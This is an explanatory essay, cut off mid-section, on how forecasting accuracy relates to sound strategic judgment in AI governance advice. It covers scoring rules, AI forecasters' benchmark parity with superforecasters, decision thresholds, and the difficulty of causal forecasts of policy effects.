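# Forecasting skill and strategic judgment in advice on AI governance

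## Forecasts, recommendations and track records

Forecasting skill is the ability to give accurate probabilities for future events. Strategic judgment covers the other skills that good advice requires: identifying the problem, finding courses of action, weighing what matters and choosing when the odds are unclear. Advisers on AI governance (the laws, standards and agreements that control how AI is built and used) need both, but forecasting skill is much easier to measure.

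Suppose an adviser tells a minister that there is a 30% chance of a severe AI incident within three years, and recommends requiring developers to get approval before they release a new model. If the adviser has defined "severe", for example by the number of deaths or the amount of damage, anyone can score the forecast after three years. The recommendation has no date on which it can be checked. If no incident occurs, the advice could have been good or bad, whether or not the minister followed it.

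### Scoring a forecast

The usual mark is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened, where an event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. For the adviser's 30% the sums are:

- incident: (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49
- no incident: (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09

A forecaster who says 50% to everything gets 0.25 every time, so 0.25 is roughly the mark of knowing nothing. (Some tournaments add the gaps for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles every figure.)

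If the true chance of an event is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², where lower is better. The first term is luck, which no forecaster can reduce, and the second is a penalty for stating anything other than p. With a true chance of 30%, an adviser who says 30% will average 0.21, and one who says 10% to sound reassuring will average 0.25. On a single question, though, the reassuring adviser will usually score better, because the event usually will not happen, so it takes many questions to show which adviser is more skilled.

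A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Two forecasters can both be perfectly calibrated and still differ greatly in how useful they are. Suppose 12 of 40 possible events happen. A forecaster who gives all 40 a probability of 30% is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. Another gives 90% to ten events, nine of which happen, and 10% to the other thirty, three of which happen. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but has a better score of 0.09 and is far more useful to anyone who has to prepare for the events.

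The psychologist Philip Tetlock became known for testing the predictions of political experts. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts that in the 1980s Tetlock noticed that highly regarded analysts disagreed at a basic level about how the cold war was going. Tetlock collected checkable predictions from a widening range of experts, and his 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, reported that the specialists barely did better than random guessing. He then looked for better forecasters. Between 2011 and 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence community ran forecasting tournaments in which thousands of volunteers estimated the probabilities of world events. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, picked out roughly the top 2% each year and called them superforecasters. He and Dan Gardner described the superforecasters' habits in *Superforecasting*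 (2015).

### Where AI forecasters stand

An AI forecaster is usually a general-purpose language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that guides it through a long research process. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes trying one in the summer of 2026. He asked a system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. It answered 7%, citing 212 sources, in a run that took five minutes and cost $8. A rival system from the company Preseen answered 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%, depending on how one read the question. The agreement is encouraging, but nobody can score the forecasts until 2040, so comparisons of people with machines rely on questions that resolve within weeks or months.

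The main comparison of language models with superforecasters is ForecastBench, a project of the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock. Its dataset questions come from public statistics, such as economic series and share prices, and its market questions come from forecasting sites, such as Polymarket and Metaculus. As Epoch AI points out, the outcome of every question is still unknown, so no model can have learned the answer in training. In *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the benchmark, expert human forecasters clearly beat the best language model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that by October 2025 the best model still trailed the superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.101 against their 0.081, and projected that the two would draw level in late 2026.

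AI systems drew level with superforecasters somewhat sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported several systems whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The best, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally good, chance alone would produce a shortfall at least this large about 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind ranged from 0.14 to 0.16. On market questions, Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

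Harford reports that by October the typical superforecaster scored 68.9 on ForecastBench's accuracy index, the best AI forecaster 68.8, and ordinary members of the public 62.8. An infallible oracle would score 100, and someone who called everything an even chance would score 50. Harford's description implies that the index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097. That is much better than the 0.25 for guessing, but still far from a perfect 0.

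The claim of parity relies on human forecasts from 2024, and the institute accounts for the time gap with a statistical adjustment that it admits grows less reliable with time. *Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, a company that supplies superforecasters' work to clients, adds that the superforecasters in that 2024 exercise worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although randomized trials had found that teams do better. It also raises the possibility that AI systems copy market prices. Systems on ForecastBench may see the current price when they answer a market question, and an earlier model's forecasts had correlated with those prices at 0.994. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested this in August and found that, after allowing for the number of tests, none of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tried by then demonstrably beat the price it received. The superforecaster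 median did not demonstrably beat it either. This makes the result on market questions considerably less impressive, but it matters less for dataset questions, which come with no market price to copy.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids the stale baseline by testing its best human forecasters, whom it calls Pros, against bots on the same new questions each season. Its review of the evidence up to May 2026, *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), found the Pros still well ahead. Metaculus also distrusted most claims of parity because they came from tests on questions that had already resolved, where answers can leak into a system's research. The gap then closed in the spring tournament, where Metaculus found that a team of the ten best bots scored −1.25 against a team of ten Pros over 99 shared questions, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. A score of zero means the teams did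 equally well, and a negative score favors the Pros. The Pros won on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were bigger. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, put the summer gap at −0.26, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.935).

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | no |
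| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

Individual Pros keep a slight edge. In the spring, nine of the ten beat every individual bot; in the summer, four did.

Metaculus also runs an open contest, the Metaculus Cup, in which people and bots compete on about fifty questions a season. Humans took the top two places in the spring 2026 Cup, and Preseen's system came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville 2026) reports that on August 20 a bot called laertes led the summer Cup with 661 points to the best human's 621, and that AI forecasters held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares these contests to exhibition matches, and with so few questions luck plays a large part. But the Cups, the Pro tournaments and ForecastBench use different questions and different human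 opponents, and they all indicate that the best AI forecasters are now about as good as the best people on standard short-term questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, largely agrees, though he notes that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?") when the institute tested them about a year earlier.

### Why governance advice gets so little feedback

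Forecasters can become skilled, and prove it, because so many of their forecasts are scored. The spring tournament on Metaculus had 297 scored questions that all resolved between January and May. A new system on ForecastBench gets a provisional ranking about ten days after it enters. An adviser on AI governance may wait years for a single result and then be unable to tell from it whether the advice was good.

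Delay is part of the trouble. A legislature has to pass the approval rule, an agency has to set it up, and the incidents it is meant to prevent are rare. By the time there are results to examine, the models the adviser had in mind are several generations old. Legislators may also have passed something weaker than the adviser proposed, in which case the outcome tests a different policy.

Even a prompt result would say little, because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Suppose approval really would halve the risk of a severe incident, from 30% to 15%, and suppose the minister begins by thinking it an even bet whether approval does this or does nothing at all. The rule comes in, and three quiet years follow. Quiet years had an 85% chance if the rule works and a 70% chance if it is useless. The minister's confidence in the rule should therefore rise from 50% to 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.70),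 or about 55%. If there is an incident, it should fall to 33%, although by assumption the advice was good. (These numbers are invented, but halving the risk is a generous assumption, and smaller effects would be harder still to see.)

Medical researchers address this problem by testing a treatment on many patients, but a country makes a decision like this once. Distinguishing a 30% risk from a 15% risk by the usual standards of a clinical trial would take about 120 countries with the rule and 120 without it, a total larger than the number of countries in the world. The countries would also have to be comparable, and only a handful have companies that build the most advanced models.

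Advisers could instead be judged on forecasts that resolve within a few months and concern the same subject as their advice, such as whether an AI company will file to sell shares before a given date or how a new model will score on a test. Several efforts already collect such forecasts. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey of what AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters expect from AI. *The Wire* (2026), from the small website AI Forecast Ledger, matches each day's AI news to dated public forecasts. Alexander suggests that if automated forecasters could predict AI progress, people in AI safety could quickly use them in decisions on policy and grants, though he adds that top forecasters, both human and AI, have so far underestimated that progress.

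There is a reasonable argument for judging advisers by their forecasts. Harford observes that experts and language models are both good at sounding plausible, and a prediction that can fail is a check on the explanation that came with it. He points out that the title of Tetlock's 2005 book refers to expert judgment, which the book used forecasts to test. An adviser whose forecasts keep failing has probably misunderstood something that the recommendations depend on.

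A recommendation contains more than its forecasts. De Neufville, who has every reason to promote forecasting, concedes that decision makers find it hard to know what to do with the probability of one outcome on its own. The minister who accepts the 30% still has most of the work to do. Somebody has to frame the problem by deciding whether the danger lies in releasing models at all, in theft, or in what happens inside companies before any release. Somebody also has to come up with options, since approval may be better than doing nothing but worse than a liability law that nobody mentioned. The choice also depends on values, because a rule that prevents some harm may delay a useful medical tool, and a probability can't be used to decide how much of one is worth giving up for the other. And the minister has to act under uncertainty, when the 30% could as easily have been 5% or 60%.

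Alexander asked two AI forecasters for the chance of a US–China treaty to slow AI down, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centers, a cause his own movement was funding heavily. FutureSearch gave 1% and Preseen 2.2%. He writes in Astral Codex Ten that he had an "uh oh" moment, then decided that such questions probably lie outside what these systems are good at, and kept his hopes. He may have been making excuses, as he half admits. But someone who fully believed the 2.2% could also keep campaigning if the treaty were valuable enough and the alternatives poor enough, and the forecast doesn't measure either. This leaves open how much more a minister should trust the advice "require approval before release" when it comes from an adviser, human or AI, with an excellent forecasting record than when it comes from someone with no record.

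## How a forecast enters a recommendation

Whether the minister should require approval depends partly on the chance of an incident. Suppose a severe incident has probability p over the next three years and would cost 100. Requiring developers to get approval before release costs 10 whatever happens, and halves p. The units could be billions of dollars, if deaths and delayed products can be priced. The expected loss is 100p without the rule and 50p + 10 with it. These are equal when p = 0.2, so the rule is the better choice only when p is above this decision threshold.

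| Forecast of an incident | Expected loss without the rule | Expected loss with the rule | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 15 | 17.5 | no rule |
| 0.25 | 25 | 22.5 | approval |
| 0.30 | 30 | 25 | approval |
| 0.60 | 60 | 40 | approval |

Suppose the right recommendation changes at a probability somewhere between 0.15 and 0.25. Two advisers who estimate 0.25 and 0.6 should then give the same advice, even though they disagree far more than two who estimate 0.15 and 0.25 and should give opposite advice. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2023) gives the example of a city that cancels its New Year's Eve fireworks if the chance of a thunderstorm exceeds 60%, so it would make the same decision at 65% as at 95%.

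The threshold equals the cost of the rule divided by the loss it would prevent if an incident were otherwise certain, here 10/50. It changes if the rule works less well than hoped, if a cheaper option becomes available or if the minister cares more about one of the harms, so an accurate estimate of p is not enough to determine the advice.

Extra accuracy therefore has value only if it can move the forecast across the decision threshold. Suppose the minister starts at 0.6 and could hire a better forecaster, whose forecast is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9. The expected Brier score would improve from 0.24 to 0.15, but the minister would require approval after either forecast, so the forecaster is worth nothing. Now suppose the minister starts at 0.3 and the new forecast is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. The expected score improves by less, from 0.21 to 0.17, but a forecast of 0.1 would lead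 the minister to drop the rule. The expected loss falls from 25 to 22.5, the average of 10 and 35, so the forecaster is worth up to 2.5.

A perfect forecast of whether an incident would happen without the rule would cut the minister's expected loss from 25 to 18, because the minister could skip the rule in the 70% of cases where no incident was going to happen. So no forecast of the incident can reduce the expected loss from this decision by more than 7.

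### Quality and value

Meteorologists have long distinguished a forecast's accuracy from its usefulness. *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) describes three ways a forecast can be good. Consistency is the match between what forecasters say and what they believe. Quality is the match between the forecast and what happens. Value is the benefit decision makers get from using the forecast.

The reassuring adviser, who believes 30% but says 10%, fails on all three. The forecast is inconsistent with the adviser's belief, its expected Brier score is worse, and a minister who believes it drops the rule, which raises the expected loss from 25 to 30. Outsiders usually can't check consistency, because they see the forecast but not the belief. Brooks and Doswell (1996), who used Murphy's scheme in a study of weather forecasts, wrote that they could say nothing about consistency.

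Forecasting tournaments measure the quality of forecasts. Measuring their value would also require information about who will use them and for what, because the same forecast may be very useful to one person and useless to another. *Predictability past predictability present* adds that the value of a weather forecast depends on the user's ability to take some mitigating action. Similarly, a forecast of 0.6 is of little use to a minister who has no power to require approval.

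Murphy warned that a forecast's value can fall even as one measure of its quality improves, because quality has several aspects.

### What a score averages over

The Brier score does have a connection to decisions, and a surprisingly exact one. Imagine a crowd of decision makers whose thresholds c lie evenly between 0 and 1. Each acts if the forecast is above their own threshold. Acting when nothing happens costs c, and failing to act when the event happens costs 1 − c. (The minister fits this pattern. A needless rule wastes 10 and a missing one forgoes a net saving of 40, and costs in the ratio of 1 to 4 give a threshold of 0.2.)

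Suppose the forecast is 0.3 and the event happens. Everyone with a threshold above 0.3 has failed to act. Their losses run from 0.7, for those just above 0.3, down to zero for those near 1. Plotted against the threshold, the losses form a triangle with an area of 0.7 × 0.7 / 2 = 0.245, which is the average loss across the crowd. If the event doesn't happen, everyone with a threshold below 0.3 has acted unnecessarily, and the average loss is 0.3 × 0.3 / 2 = 0.045. The Brier scores for a forecast of 0.3 are 0.49 and 0.09, twice the average loss in each case. The same holds for any forecast, so the Brier score is twice the average loss from the decisions people would make using the forecast, if their thresholds were spread evenly.

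A score is proper if forecasters do best on it, on average, by stating what they believe. According to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), the statistician Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that every proper score is a mixture of cost-weighted errors, assuming that people set their thresholds to suit their costs. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the mathematics back to a 1966 paper and loosely compares it to the way the Fourier transform builds a function out of simple waves.

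Proper scores differ in how much weight they put on each threshold. The logarithmic score puts far more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1 than on those in the middle. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) gives its weight at threshold c as 1/(c(1 − c)), so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%. This matters for AI governance, where the worst outcomes may justify action at very low probabilities. If the threshold is 1%, forecasts of 0.5% and 2% lead to opposite advice. But if the true chance is 2%, the expected Brier score for a forecast of 0.5% is only about 0.0002 worse than for a forecast of 2%, which is too small a difference for any tournament to detect.

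People also judge advisers by how often they were right, counting a forecast as right if it was on the correct side of 50%. Flores and colleagues show that this hit rate amounts to using a single threshold of 0.5, which treats a false alarm and a miss as equally bad. They found that it was the most common measure for yes-or-no predictions at two of the three machine-learning conferences they surveyed. Under this measure, the adviser's 30% forecast counts as a prediction of "no incident", even though it supports the rule.

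### How a better score can go with worse advice

Because the Brier score averages over all thresholds, a forecaster can score better overall but do worse at the threshold that matters for a decision. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the minister must decide separately about two kinds of AI model. The true chance of an incident is 0.10 for the first and 0.30 for the second, and the costs are as before. Adviser A forecasts 0.18 for both, while Adviser B forecasts 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

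| | Model type with a true chance of 0.10 | Model type with a true chance of 0.30 | Mean squared error | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser A | says 0.18: no rule (right) | says 0.18: no rule (wrong) | 0.0104 | 40 |
| Adviser B | says 0: no rule (right) | says 0.5: approval (right) | 0.025 | 35 |

The mean squared error here is the average squared gap between the forecast and the true chance, which is the part of the Brier score that a forecaster can control. A's mean squared error is less than half of B's, but A's advice costs the minister 5 more because A's small error on the riskier type moves its forecast across the threshold, while B's larger errors don't. B would do better at any threshold between 0.10 and 0.30. A would do better below 0.10 and between 0.30 and 0.50, and these ranges give A the better overall score.

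Accuracy still limits the damage a forecast can do. A forecast leads to the wrong choice only when the threshold lies between the forecast and the true chance, and in this example the extra loss is then at most 50 times the gap between them. If an adviser is always within 0.05 of the true chance, the minister's extra loss on a decision like this is at most 2.5. The Brier score is also a sensible summary when nobody knows what the forecasts will be used for. A reversal like A's and B's happens only when the threshold falls in an unlucky place, and a much more accurate forecaster will usually be the better guide.

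With real data, a model with a worse accuracy score can still lead to better decisions. Doctors recommend the drug tamoxifen to prevent breast cancer when a woman's estimated risk is high enough, but guidelines put the threshold anywhere from 1.66% to 3%. Flores and colleagues compared four models that predict this risk, one of which they had tuned to a threshold of 2%. The tuned model had by far the worst Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. Yet across the guidelines' range of thresholds, decisions based on it had the lowest average loss, by about 18%.

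In a prediction market, the threshold is visible because it is the price. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an event has a true chance of 0.6 and a contract that pays $1 if it happens costs 50 cents. One forecaster puts the chance at 0.45 and another at 0.9. The first has the better expected Brier score, 0.2625 against 0.33, but bets against the event and loses an average of 10 cents a contract, while the second bets on it and gains 10 cents. Yang and colleagues also scored language models on 1,367 real events, mostly sports, and found that the models' ranking depended on the measure. Of the five models they highlight, Grok-4 came second on the Brier score and fourth on betting returns, but the margins of error on the returns overlap, so this is weak evidence of a real reversal. GPT-5 came first on both measures and still lost about 6 cents per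 dollar staked.

Calibration can matter more than the overall score when someone is deciding how much to risk. Yang and colleagues imagine a forecaster who only says 0% or 100% and is occasionally wrong. If one forecast in a hundred is wrong, the Brier score is an excellent 0.01, but a gambler who takes the forecasts at face value will stake everything each time and eventually lose it all. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with a worse score of 0.167 would lead the same gambler to hedge and survive. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can afford to lose the stake should prefer the first forecaster. A gambler who knew that forecaster's record could also read "100%" as 99%.

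Anyone who knows roughly where the threshold lies can look at how forecasters perform there. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) proposed Murphy diagrams, which plot a forecaster's average decision loss at each threshold. If one forecaster's curve is lower everywhere, that forecaster does better on every proper score, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains. If the curves cross, as A's and B's do, which forecaster does better depends on how the score weights the thresholds. Flores and colleagues suggest averaging only over thresholds that somebody might reasonably hold. For a minister whose threshold is between 0.15 and 0.25, B makes no mistakes.

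### Judgment as working out the payoffs

So far the figures of 100 and 10 have been taken as given. In practice somebody has to work them out. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) built a model of decisions centred on this work, which they call "judgment", a narrower term than strategic judgment. Their example is a bank deciding whether to approve a credit card payment. A prediction gives the chance of fraud. Judgment is the effort of working out how bad it would be to refuse an honest customer or to pay a thief. In *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"*, Prat (2019) notes that almost all economists assume decision makers already know such things, and calls the assumption highly unrealistic.

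In the model, the decision maker chooses between a safe action, which yields the same whatever happens, and a risky one, which may yield more or less. Suppose the safe action yields 6 and the risky one yields either 10 or 0 (these figures are also invented, and are unrelated to the approval rule). The world will be in one of two states, with chances of 55% and 45%, and prediction reveals which. In each state the risky action is equally likely to yield 10 or 0, and the decision maker learns which only through judgment, which means thinking that state through.

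Without prediction or judgment, the risky action yields 5 on average, so the decision maker takes the safe action and gets 6. Perfect prediction alone doesn't change this, because the decision maker knows which state is coming but not what the risky action would yield in it. Judgment alone raises the average payoff to 7, assuming it takes no time or effort. A quarter of the time, the decision maker learns that the risky action yields 10 in both states and can take it without knowing which is coming. Adding perfect prediction to this judgment raises the average to 8, because half the time the risky action yields 10 in the state that is coming.

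But judgment takes time. In any period the decision maker works out the payoff for a state with probability λ, and otherwise has to try again in the next period, when any payoff is worth only a fraction δ as much. On average, thinking through one state leaves the decision maker with a fraction λ/(1 − δ(1 − λ)) of the payoff, which one can call the efficiency of judgment. If λ is 0.5 and δ is 0.9, for instance, the efficiency is 0.91. The value of a perfect prediction depends on it:

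| Efficiency of judgment | Best payoff without prediction | Best payoff with prediction | Value of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 6.00 | 6.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 6.19 | 7.20 | 1.01 |
| 0.97 | 6.67 | 7.76 | 1.09 |
| 1.00 | 7.00 | 8.00 | 1.00 |

At 0.70, thinking is so slow that it isn't worth doing even for a state that is sure to come, so prediction is useless. As judgment gets easier, prediction and judgment each make the other more valuable. Near the top of the scale, each makes the other less valuable, because a decision maker who thinks very quickly can consider both states and gains less from knowing which one to think about. Agrawal and colleagues prove that there is always a cutoff at which prediction and judgment change from complements to substitutes. With these figures it is about 0.97, and most people who have worked on the costs of an AI law would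 place themselves below it.

The type of judgment matters as well. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) presents a companion model in which the decision maker knows the usual payoffs but may have overlooked a hidden opportunity or cost. Suppose the safe action again pays 6, while the risky action usually pays 10 in a good state and 0 in a bad one, and the two states are equally likely. A hidden opportunity would add 5 to the risky action's payoff in the good state, and a hidden cost would subtract 5 from it.

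Judgment, like a forecast, is useful when it changes a decision. Without a prediction, the decision maker chooses the safe action. Finding the opportunity would change that decision by raising the risky action's average payoff from 5 to 7.5, while finding the cost would only confirm it. With a reliable prediction that the good state is coming, the decision maker takes the risky action, and only finding the cost would change the decision, by cutting the payoff from 10 to 5. Better prediction therefore makes people who spot opportunities less valuable and people who spot drawbacks more valuable.

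Agrawal and colleagues find that when a person is equally good at spotting reasons for and against a risky action, better prediction makes that person more valuable only if the possible loss from the action, compared with playing safe, is more than twice the possible gain. If allowing a release without approval counts as the risky action, people who fear a severe incident fear a loss that large relative to the gain. On this model, better forecasts of AI incidents should make it more useful to have someone who notices what is wrong with letting a release go ahead.

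Prat gives an example of an organization that has the prediction but lacks the judgment. A university could train an AI system to predict applicants' grades quite accurately, but the university would still not know how far good grades serve its long-term aims, such as producing graduates who are ethical and successful. It is easy to assess the person in charge on whether admitted students get high grades, but that goal may have little to do with what the university wants. A government that picks advisers by Brier score runs a similar risk.

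The model has only one decision maker, as Agrawal and colleagues point out, so it leaves out how AI companies would react to an approval rule. The paper also treats judgment as something only people do, which looks dated now that the language models used as forecasters will readily estimate a rule's costs too. A more important limit for policy advice is that the decision maker starts with a complete list of states and only two actions, and so cannot discover that the question was badly framed or come up with a third option.

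### The elements of a good decision

Decision analysts, who help organizations make large choices, use a longer list. *Decision Quality* (Spetzler, Winter and Meyer, 2016) divides a decision into six elements. The right-hand column applies them to the approval rule.

| Element | In the approval example |
|---|---|
| An appropriate frame | treating the release of new models as the source of the danger |
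| Creative alternatives | approval, no rule, and anything nobody has proposed yet |
| Relevant and reliable information | the 30% forecast, and the estimate that approval halves the risk |
| Clear values and tradeoffs | the costs of 100 and 10 |
| Sound reasoning | comparing 100p with 50p + 10 |
| Commitment to action | passing the law and paying for an agency to enforce it |

Forecasts belong under information. An adviser's forecasting record suggests how far to trust the 30%, but it is much weaker evidence about whether approval would halve the risk, which is a different kind of forecast. The judgment that Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb model belongs under values and tradeoffs.

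*Requirements of Decision Quality* (2016), by the consulting firm Strategic Decisions Group, compares the six elements to a chain and holds that a decision is no better than its weakest link. The approval example shows that this rule of thumb is too strict. The adviser's forecast is a very weak link, 0.6 when the true chance is 0.3, but the minister still makes the right choice. The comparison works better for commitment to action, because the minister gains nothing from getting the other five elements right if the legislature will not pass the rule.

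## Forecasting what a policy would change

The estimate that approval would halve the 30% chance of a severe incident is a causal forecast, a prediction of how an outcome would differ if the government took one action and all else stayed the same. If approval cut the risk by only a fifth, the chance of an incident would fall from 30% to 24%. The expected loss would then be 24 + 10 = 34 with the rule and 30 without it, so the right advice would be to leave the rule out, even though the 30% forecast is unchanged. At a 30% risk, approval lowers the expected loss only if it cuts the risk by more than a third.

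A causal forecast compares what would happen with and without a policy, and only one of those futures will occur. Forecasting records rarely include such forecasts, because most questions in tournaments and benchmarks are about whether an event will happen, such as a bill passing.

Conditional forecasts don't reliably solve this problem. A tournament could ask forecasters for the chance of severe harm if a law passes and the chance if it doesn't, then score whichever forecast turned out to apply. But both forecasts can be accurate even when the difference between them is not a reliable estimate of the law's effect.

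### How accurate conditional forecasts can mislead

Suppose there is a 25% chance of a warning incident, in which an AI system does serious but limited damage. A warning alarms legislators, so a safety law passes with probability 0.8 after a warning and 0.1 otherwise. A warning is also a sign that AI systems really are dangerous. Without the law, severe harm follows with probability 0.4 after a warning and 0.1 otherwise, and the law halves the risk in both cases. In 4,000 imaginary histories that fit this description, the results would be:

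| | Histories with the law | Severe harm | Histories without the law | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 800 | 160 (20%) | 200 | 80 (40%) |
| No warning | 300 | 15 (5%) | 2,700 | 270 (10%) |
| Total | 1,100 | 175 (16%) | 2,900 | 350 (12%) |

The law halves the risk of harm in every case, yet harm follows in about 16% of histories with the law and 12% of those without it. Someone who took that gap for the law's effect would think the law raises the risk by about a third. The gap arises because the law mostly passes in dangerous times, and 73% of the histories with the law had a warning, against 7% of those without. Statisticians call the warning a confounder because it affects both whether the law passes and whether harm follows.

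The causal forecast is that harm would follow in 8.75% of the 4,000 histories if all of them had the law, and in 17.5% if none did. An adviser who answered the tournament's conditional questions with these figures would look miscalibrated, and would get a Brier score about 0.004 worse, on average, than one who answered 16% with the law and 12% without it. The second adviser has answered the questions correctly, but it would be a mistake to treat those answers as advice about the law.

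The same difficulty arises with real forecasts. *Prediction market does not imply causation*, by the blogger Dynomight, looks at a 2022 market on whether anyone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year. The market put the chance at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and other prices implied 5.4% if it didn't. Clashes between NATO and Russian planes over a no-fly zone could explain the gap. But declaring one would also reveal that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had thought, and so more likely to send tanks as well. Dynomight thinks the first explanation is probably right, but the prices alone can't show which one is. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) had already given an example in which who leads North Korea affects both a US election and the risk of a nuclear attack.

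### Building a causal forecast from conditional ones

In the example, the forecaster can avoid the problem by treating cases with and without a warning separately. After a warning, the chance of harm is 20% with the law and 40% without it. If there is no warning, the chance is 5% with the law and 10% without it. The overall chance of a warning is 25%, so weighting the first pair of figures by 25% and the second by 75% gives the causal figures of 8.75% with the law and 17.5% without it.

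Alexander reports that people at the Forecasting Research Institute suggested doing this on a large scale with AI forecasters. The forecaster would list things that might affect both the policy and the outcome, and give a probability for every combination of them. Ten yes-or-no variables make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a person but might only cost somewhat more with an AI system. Alexander says that at least one company already tries something like this, but that nobody has studied how well it works.

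Dynomight discusses a similar scheme for prediction markets and dislikes it. The list has to include everything that influences both the policy and the outcome, but nothing through which the policy influences the outcome. For instance, if the law works by making developers delay risky releases, a forecaster who held the number of delays fixed would find that the law did nothing. Some confounders will also be missing from any list, such as a secret intelligence report that has persuaded the minister to act.

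### How well AI forecasters do

The method also needs AI forecasters to be good at conditional questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found them significantly worse at these than at plain ones, and Alexander reports that the models at the time seemed not to fully understand what a conditional question was. The experts he spoke to in late 2026 expected gradual improvement. They thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on such questions, but would not guess how it compared with an average smart person. The institute expected better measurements within a few months.

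Companies already sell these forecasts. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes a service that forecasts both branches together so that they stay consistent. This removes one source of error but not all of them, since the 16% and 12% in the warning example are also consistent.

Models that forecast series of numbers provide more exact evidence. Bai (2026), in *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, tested such models on two physical systems with randomized controls, where the true effect of changing a setting was measurable. The models underestimated the effects by a factor of two to five. In computer-generated data, Bai could recover much of the true effect from the internal representations of two of the models, even though their forecasts did not use that information. Further training closed 52–61% of the gap and made ordinary forecasts only 1–3% worse, so the weakness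 comes at least partly from how the models were trained. The language models that people use to forecast world events are different, and may do better because their training text describes many experiments.

Causal forecasts of world events are harder to test because nobody can re-run history. IARPA, the agency behind the tournaments of 2011 to 2015, noted in its program outline *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* that little research had measured the accuracy of claims about what would have happened otherwise. IARPA had hundreds of people make predictions about complex simulations instead of world events.

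The Forecasting Research Institute now does something similar with AI forecasters. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which rival civilizations found cities, develop technology and fight. Forecasters read a report on the state of a game at turn 60 and predict, for example, how many cities a civilization will have at turn 240. To test causal forecasts, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing, let the copy run and score the forecasts against the result.

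They have tried two changes so far: switching a civilization's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. For each of nine models, they compared its original forecasts with those it made after being told of the change, and scored both against the changed game. The updated forecasts had better average scores for every model, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. This is a weak test, because a model passes if it does better than it would have by ignoring the change.

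Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a Brier score of 0.169 on plain questions and 0.165 when the question contained a condition that changed nothing. When the condition was a switch to a republic, its score rose to 0.360, much worse than the 0.25 it would have received for answering 50% to every question. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the model was reacting to the change itself and not just to the word "if". The result also suggests that a model can forecast competently in general and still badly misjudge the effect of a change.

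Lee and colleagues call these trials demonstrations, and all ten models date from 2025. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CIVWORLDBENCH*, used the same game with newer models and also found that models that make strong plain forecasts do not consistently predict the effects of interventions well. Freeciv's civilizations follow fixed rules, whereas AI companies would look for ways around a law. Alexander argues that researchers could still use the game to measure how much less accurate AI forecasters are on causal questions than on plain ones, even if every kind of question is harder in the real world. That seems a reasonable hope, but nobody has tested it.

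### Forecasts of what safeguards would do

The Forecasting Research Institute has also asked people what AI safeguards would achieve. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters. They asked for the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that killed more than 100,000 people. They then asked how that probability would change if AI systems reached various levels of ability, and if governments and companies adopted safeguards.

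The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, gives the median expert's answers:

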